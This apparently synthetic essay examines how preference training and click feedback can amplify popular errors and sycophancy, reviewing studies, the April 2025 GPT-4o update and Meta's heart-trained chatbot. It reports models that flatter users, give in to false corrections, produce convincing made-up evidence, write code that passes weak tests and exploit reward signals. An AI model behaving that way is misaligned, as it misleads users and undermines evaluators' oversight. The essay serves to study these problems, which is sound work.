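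Both "antibiotics will clear up your cold" and "antibiotics don't work against viruses" are ordinary sentences. People often hear statements like the second from doctors or read them in health leaflets, so a rater who likes familiar wording could easily prefer it. This preference puts a correct answer at a disadvantage only if its wording is unusual, and a writer can often reword the answer without changing its meaning.

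The log-probability of an answer combines two things, which can be written separately:

$$\ln \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{answer}) = \ln P(\text{claim}) + \ln P(\text{wording} \mid \text{claim})$$

The first term is how often the base model makes the claim, which should be somewhat related to how often people write it. The second is how predictable the words are, given the claim. The second term matters far more in long answers. If the base model makes one claim three times as often as another, that adds only 1.1 to the difference between two answers. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratios imply that paired answers typically differed by about 0.6 per token, which adds up to 60 over 100 tokens. Their estimate of $\alpha$ therefore mostly reflects how the answers were worded, and is only weak evidence about whether raters favour popular claims.

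Sharpening can still make a model state one claim more often than another because of how the claims are worded. Suppose the base model makes two equally good claims half the time each. It always words the first the same way, but splits the second evenly among five wordings, each with a probability of 0.1. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 squares the probabilities, so the first claim's single wording has a weight of 0.25 and the second claim's five wordings have a total weight of 0.05. The first claim therefore rises from 50% of answers to 83%. Folk remedies would benefit from this because they are often phrased as sayings, but so would health campaign slogans.

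### Do trained models favour predictable text?

If raters reward familiar wording, a model trained on their choices might learn to reward it too. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families have published versions from successive stages of training: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained on preferences between answers. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

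Training did make the writing more predictable. The average surprise per token (the negative log-probability), measured with the other family's base model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and by about 25% for Zephyr's. But almost all of the fall came when the models learned to imitate examples. After DPO, the preference stage, the stories were slightly *less* predictable by this measure than just before it. If raters' preferences were the main cause of predictable writing, DPO should have made the stories more predictable.

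Training hardly changed the models' judgements of which of two stories was better. In the main estimates, no trained version favoured the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten writing prompts, and an increase of up to about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories before any preference training.

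A model asked for its verdict differs from a reward model, and short stories have no correct answers. Every pair also compares stories from different training stages, so a preference for the style of later stages could hide a preference for predictable text. Still, if typicality bias strongly shaped what models learn to value, we might expect to see some of it here.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models directly and found that their scores correlate weakly with the styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each text was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, and could be positive or negative. But subtracting the other models' probabilities removes whatever makes a text probable under all of them, so the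 result is little evidence for or against a general preference for common wording.

### Questions whose common answer is false

In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Liu repeatedly asked models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted how often all of a model's answers to a question were similarly worded. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained as an assistant. The rate was much lower for other assistants, at 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. In the Zephyr family, it rose from zero for the base model to 1.5% after imitation and 4.0% after DPO. Preference training therefore narrowed Zephyr's answers, though it didn't make Zephyr's stories more predictable to an outside model.

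The sharpening formula predicts this narrowing, but a repeated answer can be right or wrong. To find out whether errors became more common, researchers would have to compare the share of answers that repeat each misconception before and after preference training.

TruthfulQA also has a flaw that matters for any test of wording, because surface features of its answers help reveal which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six of these features, such as length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature, since the truth about a misconception is often that something *doesn't* happen. Whatever it had learned about the facts, a reward model could therefore score well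 by favouring negative answers, or badly by favouring yes, as White found Bing's users did.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs in which the six features most strongly indicated the correct answer. In the 476 left of the original 790, those features barely help to identify it. These pairs would make a fairer test of whether reward models favour popular errors. MedHallu, a benchmark of false medical answers, had an even larger imbalance than TruthfulQA, so medical tests need the same check.

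Famous names are another kind of familiarity. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table shows accuracy on one set of 874 questions.

| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All wrong options more famous than the correct one | Correct option the most famous |
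|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |

The two stronger models, both from 2025, scored about six or seven points lower when the wrong options were famous. The four smaller models did about as well as before or better, perhaps because some famous names were obviously irrelevant. The effect is much smaller than the paper's title suggests. Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a strong correlation between choosing famous options and being wrong, but a model that makes a mistake has to choose a more famous option when every wrong option is more famous than the right one.

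The same problem affects Abdallah and colleagues' comparison of Zephyr with its base model, Mistral-7B. The correlation was $-0.87$ for both, which they take as evidence that RLHF doesn't help. But the choice of options largely guarantees this correlation, so it can't show whether preference training made the bias better or worse. An answer's fame also doesn't show that people believe it. One model wrongly chose the French queen Marguerite of Valois over the less famous Marie de' Medici, but few people are likely to have had any view on that question.

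## How training enlarges or shrinks a bias in the ratings

Suppose a base model repeats a popular mistake about colds in 40% of its answers and is correct in the rest. If 60% of raters prefer the mistake, a reward model that fits their choices scores the mistake $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, above the correct answer. Training with $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the odds of the mistake by $1.5^{1/0.2} = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and its share of answers rises to 84%. If only 45% of raters prefer the mistake, the same training multiplies its odds by about 0.37, and its share falls to 20%.

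Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same rule in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which means stronger optimisation than in this example. At $\beta = 0.1$, the mistake would end up at 97% in the first case and 8% in the second.

Slocum and colleagues mainly worry about questions of opinion, where a view that 55% of people hold shouldn't fill nearly all of a chatbot's answers. They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which keeps answers close to what the base model would write and also keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights these two effects separately. With the weight on variety set to 1 and the other left at 0.2, the mistake would appear 58% and 43% of the time in the two cases, close to the raters' split. On a factual question, this limits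 the damage when most raters are wrong but makes poor use of their judgement when most are right. Slocum and colleagues accept that exaggerating the majority's preference can help when raters disagree because of random mistakes, since it then works like a majority vote.

### When an error gains ground

In practice a model can express each claim in many ways, and the reward model scores some versions higher than others. Shapira and colleagues prove a rule that covers this. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ contains the error and 0 if it doesn't. Written with the penalty weight $\beta$ (they use its inverse), the change in the error's share of answers to a prompt is

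$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\bigl(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the base model's answers, those with the error tend to get larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$. Because $g$ is always 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. Let $q$ be the error's share before training, and let $m_{\text{wrong}}$ and $m_{\text{right}}$ be the average weights of wrong and right answers. Then

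$$\text{change} = \frac{q(1-q)\,(m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{right}})}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average weight of all answers. In the case where 60% of raters prefer the mistake, this is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times (7.59 - 1)/3.64$, or about 0.435, which takes the mistake from 40% to 84%.

The factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero when the base model almost always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model is practically immune to this kind of amplification, but how confident it has to be depends on $\beta$. If the base model makes the mistake 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the mistaken answer, training with $\beta = 0.2$ raises the rate to 7%, while training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 37%.

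A base model's confidence also makes its errors harder to correct. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer with a base probability of exactly 0 or 1 keeps that probability whatever raters prefer. If the base model never gives the correct answer, the reward model cannot make that answer more likely.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is roughly $1 + r/\beta$, so whether training makes an error more or less common depends only on average scores. The error becomes more common if wrong answers score higher on average than right ones. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers have more influence and can reverse this result.

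Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. For example, suppose every wrong answer scores 1, while 90% of right answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3, so right answers average 0.3. If 40% of answers are wrong at the start, weak optimisation with $\beta = 2$ raises that share to 45%, but stronger optimisation with $\beta = 0.5$ cuts it to 11%, because the right answers that score 3 become much more common. A few very persuasive defences of an error could become more common in the same way.

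Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. The change in the error's share is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\bigl(g,\, U^{N-1}\bigr)$$

where $U$ is the proportion of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question, so $U^{N-1}$ is the chance that it beats the other $N-1$ draws. If every wrong answer outscores every right one, the error wins unless all the draws are right. With four draws and a 40% starting share, the error wins $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%, of the time. If every right answer outscores every wrong one, the error wins only 3% of the time.

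Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny preference can have the same effect as a large one. If 51% of raters prefer the mistake, reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.2$ raises its share of answers from 40% to 45%, while choosing the highest-scored of four answers could raise it to 87%. The effect is less extreme with real answers because the scores of those with and without the mistake overlap.

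### Where the score gap comes from

Let $B$ be the raters' average log-odds of preferring an answer that agrees with the asker's false belief over one that corrects it. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, $B$ equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting answers.

If the model doesn't fit perfectly, the difference is still at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

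where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, and all the probabilities, real and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every pair, so $B$ is 0.41, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the predictions are off by an average of two percentage points, the agreeing answers must still score at least 0.18 higher on average. With an average error of five points, the formula no longer guarantees that they score higher at all.

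Shapira and colleagues also suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they share the asker's beliefs by definition. They haven't tested this. If they are right, hiring independent raters would reduce the bias for unusual beliefs but help much less with popular ones, since many of the independent raters would share them.

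### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common these score gaps are, Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and other collections. The asker either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the first answer they got. In one prompt, the asker tentatively suggests that muscle can turn into fat without exercise.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the asker and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored them. The answers written to support the asker scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

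Corrections therefore scored higher for most prompts. The figure is also uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for that. Some prompts didn't contain a false belief, such as one that asked the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a version of Llama 3 trained only on example answers. As they drew more answers per prompt, the selected answer became more likely to agree where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely to agree where it had favoured correction. This was likely, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but it confirms that the reward model's preference carried over from one language model's answers to another's.

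A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall. The theory doesn't predict this from the 30–40% figure alone, because correction was favoured on most prompts. Perhaps the shifts towards agreement were larger than the shifts away from it, or the reward used to train that version favoured agreement more often.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

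$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. Suppose the asker in the opening example had stated the popular mistake, so that repeating it counts as agreement. If 60% of raters prefer the mistake, the penalty is $0.2 \times \ln 7.59$, or 0.41, which cancels the score gap and keeps the mistake at 40%. If 45% prefer it, the penalty is zero and training still reduces the mistake to 20%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is the closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

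The penalty needs software that reliably detects agreement, and developers have to know which askers are mistaken. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

A more basic limitation for popular errors is that the penalty never applies when someone states no belief and just asks whether antibiotics cure colds. To penalize the error in such cases, developers would have to detect the false claim itself, and if they could do that reliably, they could reward correct answers directly.

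### Sycophancy without human raters

A chatbot can become more sycophantic after preference training even if no person preferred the sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers used other AI models to produce its preference data. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

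Almost half of the preference data came from a simple rule, under which an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, counted as better than one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The large model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. If the label always favours one model, DPO rewards whatever that model does more often than the other, including behaviour that no example shows. A search of the whole dataset of about 260,000 pairs found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not give in to a false correction in any of them.

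The effect depended on how the developers chose the pairs. Sycophancy fell slightly when Tülu 3, another open model, was trained with DPO on answers that a GPT model had picked from a varied pool. It more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on answers from the same two Qwen models.

These results fit Shapira and colleagues' claim that optimisation amplifies a bias already present in the reward. But the bias came from the choice of models that wrote the answers, so a rise in sycophancy after preference training doesn't prove that human raters liked being agreed with. A popular error could spread or disappear in the same way, depending on whether the favoured model repeats it more or less often.

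### Do people become easier to mislead?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. One language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote code to solve programming problems.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code tended to write only a few simple tests.

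People then judged answers the model gave before and after training. The 35 evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 students in the programming task had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

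| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all answers (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved about 24 percentage points more of the incorrect reading answers and 18 points more of the incorrect programs, although the models were hardly more accurate. The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried.

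However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found from the code that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage during training, and in 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

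Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up with the general reward it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or its instructions must also have contributed.

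Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time available. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention this choice. They also acknowledge that they retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problem descriptions, so that result may hold up better.

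The original reading experiment is best understood as a test of what happens when the reward carries almost no information about correctness. A similar situation may arise when laypeople rate medical answers they can't check. But the experiment isn't evidence that RLHF normally makes chatbots misleading. Its questions were also about particular passages, so there were no popular misconceptions to exploit.

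### Accuracy before and after training

A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same while its accuracy rises sharply on some questions and falls sharply on others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the popular mistake on 30% of questions, and 45% prefer it on the rest. With the base model and $\beta$ from the opening example, training more than doubles the mistakes on the first set of questions and halves them on the second. The overall share of mistakes only falls from 40% to 39%.

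*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports the largest decline. After four older models with up to 7 billion parameters were trained on HH-RLHF, their accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about misconceptions fell by an average of 25%. But most of the fall came in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate the answers raters had chosen. No reward model or DPO was involved yet, so optimising for the raters' preferences can't explain that part.

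The results are more favourable when the preference stage is considered alone. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports scores for OLMo-2-1B, a small model, before and after DPO on five datasets. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 1.6 to 2.3 points with four datasets and fell by 0.4 points with the fifth, a programming dataset. HelpSteer, which Zhang and colleagues used to study familiar wording, raised the score from 42.1 to 43.8. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by little more than a point in either direction.

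Small gains on TruthfulQA call for some caution because Namjoo and colleagues showed that a model can do fairly well on it by favouring negative answers. Still, other work also suggests that preference training can reduce popular errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The paper attributes the confident errors that remain to how tests are scored, with little role for raters. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on them reward guesses.

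Accuracy improves most reliably when the preferred answers are the more accurate ones. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) paired answers containing false statements with corrected versions and trained a reward model to prefer the corrections. RLHF with this model reduced factual errors, most clearly on biomedical and general questions and only slightly in more specialised fields such as science.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, 2026) tests a more direct change to the labels. The method swapped the labels whenever the preferred answer was less factual than the rejected one. It also put more weight on pairs with a clear difference in accuracy and added some deliberately false answers. Across seven models, this produced fewer factual errors than ordinary DPO. The opening example would lead us to expect this, since swapping the labels turns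 a majority for the error into a majority against it.

Raters can also cause more errors without believing any of them. *FLAME* (2024) reports that the usual reward often favours longer and more detailed answers, which led models to make more false claims. A longer answer about colds has more room for mistakes, but those mistakes could be obscure slips about dosages or dates rather than popular misconceptions.

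Measured accuracy also depends on the question format. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares what a model was told about the facts with what it then claimed, using a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after it, but multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still largely identify the truth and had become less likely to report it. A multiple-choice test such as the one Li and colleagues used could miss this change entirely, so a model whose score holds steady may still repeat popular errors more often in conversation.

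## Feedback loops from clicks and from chatbot users

A reward model trained on a fixed set of ratings learns from choices people have already made. A search engine that ranks by clicks, however, influences the clicks it will use next. A page's rank affects how many people look at it and therefore how many click, and the engine uses those clicks to rank the page in later searches. An advantage that a wrong page gains in one round can thus carry over into the next.

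### How a page keeps its place

In the earlier example of a search about colds, everyone looks at the top result and 40% look at the one below. Of those who look, 30% click the page that wrongly recommends antibiotics and 35% click the correct one. An engine that orders the pages by raw clicks would record these totals per 1,000 searches:

| Starting order | Clicks on the wrong page | Clicks on the correct page | Next order |
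|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page first | 300 | 140 | Wrong page first |
| Correct page first | 120 | 350 | Correct page first |

Whichever of the two pages starts on top stays there, even though people who look at both slightly prefer the correct one. The feedback loop preserves a good early ranking as easily as a bad one.

A search engine can erase the wrong page's lead in clicks by putting the correct page first for a while. Suppose the engine ranks by total clicks, and the wrong page has built up a lead of 160 clicks over 1,000 searches. With the correct page first, that lead shrinks by 230 clicks per 1,000 searches, so it disappears after about 700 searches.

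An error is much harder to dislodge when many people believe it. If 40% of people who look at the wrong page's result click it, and only 20% of those who look at the correct page's result do, the wrong page builds a lead of 320 clicks in its first 1,000 searches at the top. Once the correct page is on top, it recovers only 40 clicks per 1,000 searches, so it needs 8,000 searches to catch up.

### How slowly new pages become popular

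The first studies of this loop were about links, because search engines at the time relied heavily on PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the pages linking to a page. People can link only to pages they have found, and they find many through search. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both downloads. The 20% of pages with the most incoming links gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

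Popular pages would attract more new links even without search engines, since people who follow links reach them more often. To estimate what search adds, Cho and Roy compared two mathematical models. Let $P$ be the share of web users who currently like a page and $Q$ the share who would like it if everyone had visited. In both models, popularity grows according to

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = c\,P^{k}\,(Q - P)$$

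where $c$ is a constant, $P^k$ determines how many visits the page gets, and $Q - P$ reflects how many potential admirers haven't yet found it. If people only follow links, visits are proportional to popularity, so $k = 1$.

Cho and Roy modelled people who find pages only through search by combining two measurements. In the logs of AltaVista, an early search engine, clicks were proportional to a page's rank to the power $-3/2$, and rank was proportional to PageRank to the power $-3/2$. Together, these make visits proportional to PageRank to the power $k = 9/4$. A page that 90% of users like gets 140 times as many visits as one that 10% like, compared with 9 times as many if people only follow links.

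In the models, a new page that everyone would like starts with only one user in 100 million liking it. It becomes popular in under 25 units of time if people follow links, but takes about 1,650, or 66 times as long, if they rely on search.

That figure depends heavily on how obscure the page is at the start. With $k = 9/4$, the waiting time is roughly proportional to the starting popularity to the power $-5/4$. A page that began with one admirer in 10 million would therefore need only about 93 units, around four times as long as if people followed links. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same engine and gets the same list, and that nobody hears of a page any other way.

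Cho and Roy define a page's quality, $Q$, as the chance that a visitor will like it, so a page with a comforting falsehood can have high $Q$. Their model predicts that search delays new pages of every kind, including those with new errors. This delay protects old errors only when new pages correct them, as might happen after a large clinical trial overturns a common treatment.

### Why varied questions weaken the loop

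If search worked as Cho and Roy's model assumes, traffic would be extremely concentrated on sites with many links. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006), Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues checked this with data on 28,164 websites. They got counts of incoming links from Yahoo and three months of traffic data from Alexa, a company whose browser toolbar recorded the sites its users visited. The table shows how much more traffic a site would get under each account if it had ten times as many links as another.

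| | Traffic is proportional to links to the power | Extra traffic from ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 10 times |
| People only search, with Fortunato and colleagues' measurements | 1.8 | 63 times |
| People only search, with Cho and Roy's measurements | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Observed | about 0.8 | 6 times |

Heavily linked sites got less traffic than either kind of model predicted, even the kind that left out search engines. The observed figure is approximate because a single power law fits only part of the data.

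Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to people searching for different things. A query returns only the pages that match it, so a page with few links can come first if its subject is unusual enough. When they added the range of result-list sizes from real queries to the search model, it closely reproduced the observed traffic. Another possibility they mention is that people are less inclined to link to sites that search engines already make easy to find.

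This is good evidence against the fear that a few sites would take over the web, but weaker evidence about medical errors. Varied interests spread traffic across different questions, and a wrong page needs to rank first for only one of them. Many people ask whether antibiotics cure colds, and many pages compete to answer, so the loop could be nearly at full strength for that question. Someone with an unusual question about a rare disease is more likely to find an obscure page.

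*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) tested more directly whether ranking by popularity hides better items. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers visited a website with 1,000 jokes and quotations and voted on how funny the items were. For half of the visitors, the site ranked items strictly by the number of "funny" votes from that group. For the other half, it inserted items that nobody had yet viewed, in random order, starting at rank 21. The researchers kept replacing old items with new ones of similar quality.

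In the last 15 days of the experiment, the share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the group that saw the unviewed items. Visits fell with rank almost exactly as AltaVista's clicks had, so the volunteers behaved much like searchers. But each ranking ran only once, and a few early votes could have affected all the later results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Votes are a fair measure of a joke's quality, because a good joke is one that people find funny. Showing people previously unseen medical pages would improve the results only if those people preferred the correct page.

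### Whether repeated rating creates a loop

A single round of ratings for RLHF has no exposure loop, because raters don't know how many other people have seen or chosen either answer. But developers often collect new ratings of the latest model's answers and train again.

Suppose each newly trained model becomes the base for the next round, and raters' preferences don't change. Each round then multiplies the odds of a popular mistake by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, as in a single round of training, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the mistake. The table assumes a starting model that makes the mistake 40% of the time and weak optimisation ($\beta = 1$).

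| Raters who prefer the mistake | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 45% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 27% | 23% |

Four rounds have the same effect as one round of stronger optimisation with $\beta = 0.25$. Repetition therefore amplifies the majority's preference but, unlike ranking by raw clicks, doesn't give an answer an extra advantage for already being common. In repeated RLHF, a mistake that most raters reject becomes rarer each round, however common it was at the start, whereas the wrong page in the search example kept its place even though people preferred the correct one.

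A weaker kind of exposure bias can still arise when raters see only the model's own answers. If a model makes a mistake with probability $q$, the chance that exactly one of two answers contains it is $2q(1-q)$. That is 48% when the mistake appears in 40% of answers, but only 6% when it appears in 97%. At the higher rate, raters rarely compare the mistake with the truth, so there is little recent evidence for correcting the reward model. Developers can avoid this by including answers from other models or from people.

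*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most detailed public account of repeated training rounds. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta selected recent conversations with real users, asked trained annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and trained new reward models and a new chat model. In week-long tests on randomly assigned users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both how many people used the characters and how much they used them.

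The exception was version 12. Its replies got higher scores from the reward model than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testing. Active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and engagement rose again with later versions.

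Meta also limited each character to 3% of the selected conversations, however popular it was. Without that limit, the characters with the most users would have supplied most of the training data, and later versions would have improved mainly at playing them. This imbalance is exposure bias in the choice of prompts, and a simple cap can control it.

These results show that a company can run such a loop for more than a year and keep increasing engagement, but not whether false beliefs spread. The characters were meant for entertainment and companionship. Meta checked each version on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure how often a chatbot repeats a misconception in conversation.

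### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot company can also train on what users do with the answers instead of using annotators, which brings RLHF much closer to click-based search. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

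The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the thumbs signal and other changes, including those to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial separately. It said that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight of the thumbs signal can make a model give agreeable mistakes much more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction scores 0.5 higher than an agreeable mistake on the main signal but 1.0 lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the correction's total score is 0.2 higher than the mistake's. At a weight of 0.6, it is 0.1 lower. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a base model that gives each answer half the time, this change in weight raises the mistake's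 share of answers from 12% to 73%.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to reward the same agreeableness that training had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

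Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it started restoring the previous version. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also said that behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release even when user trials looked good.

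OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might well reduce flattery, which people can tire of, but it would do less to correct the belief that antibiotics cure colds. Colds go away on their own, so someone who took antibiotics on a chatbot's advice would probably recover and remain satisfied.

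The episode is strong evidence that a reward can come to favour agreement and that trials based on approval can fail to catch it. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report a test that removed only that signal. The feedback loop also barely had time to start, since OpenAI withdrew the model within days. OpenAI described the fault as sycophancy, not a bias towards popular beliefs.

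### Training a chatbot on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that isolates the effect of user reactions. People can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had relative to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

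| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

After the training, people gave more hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful, but a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons rated it less helpful. With the highest weight on hearts, it also learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in message after message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often add one when they end a conversation.

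People tend to react when a chatbot says goodbye, whatever they think of the message, much as they tend to click on high-ranked search results. Han and colleagues did not correct for this tendency, and the model exploited it.

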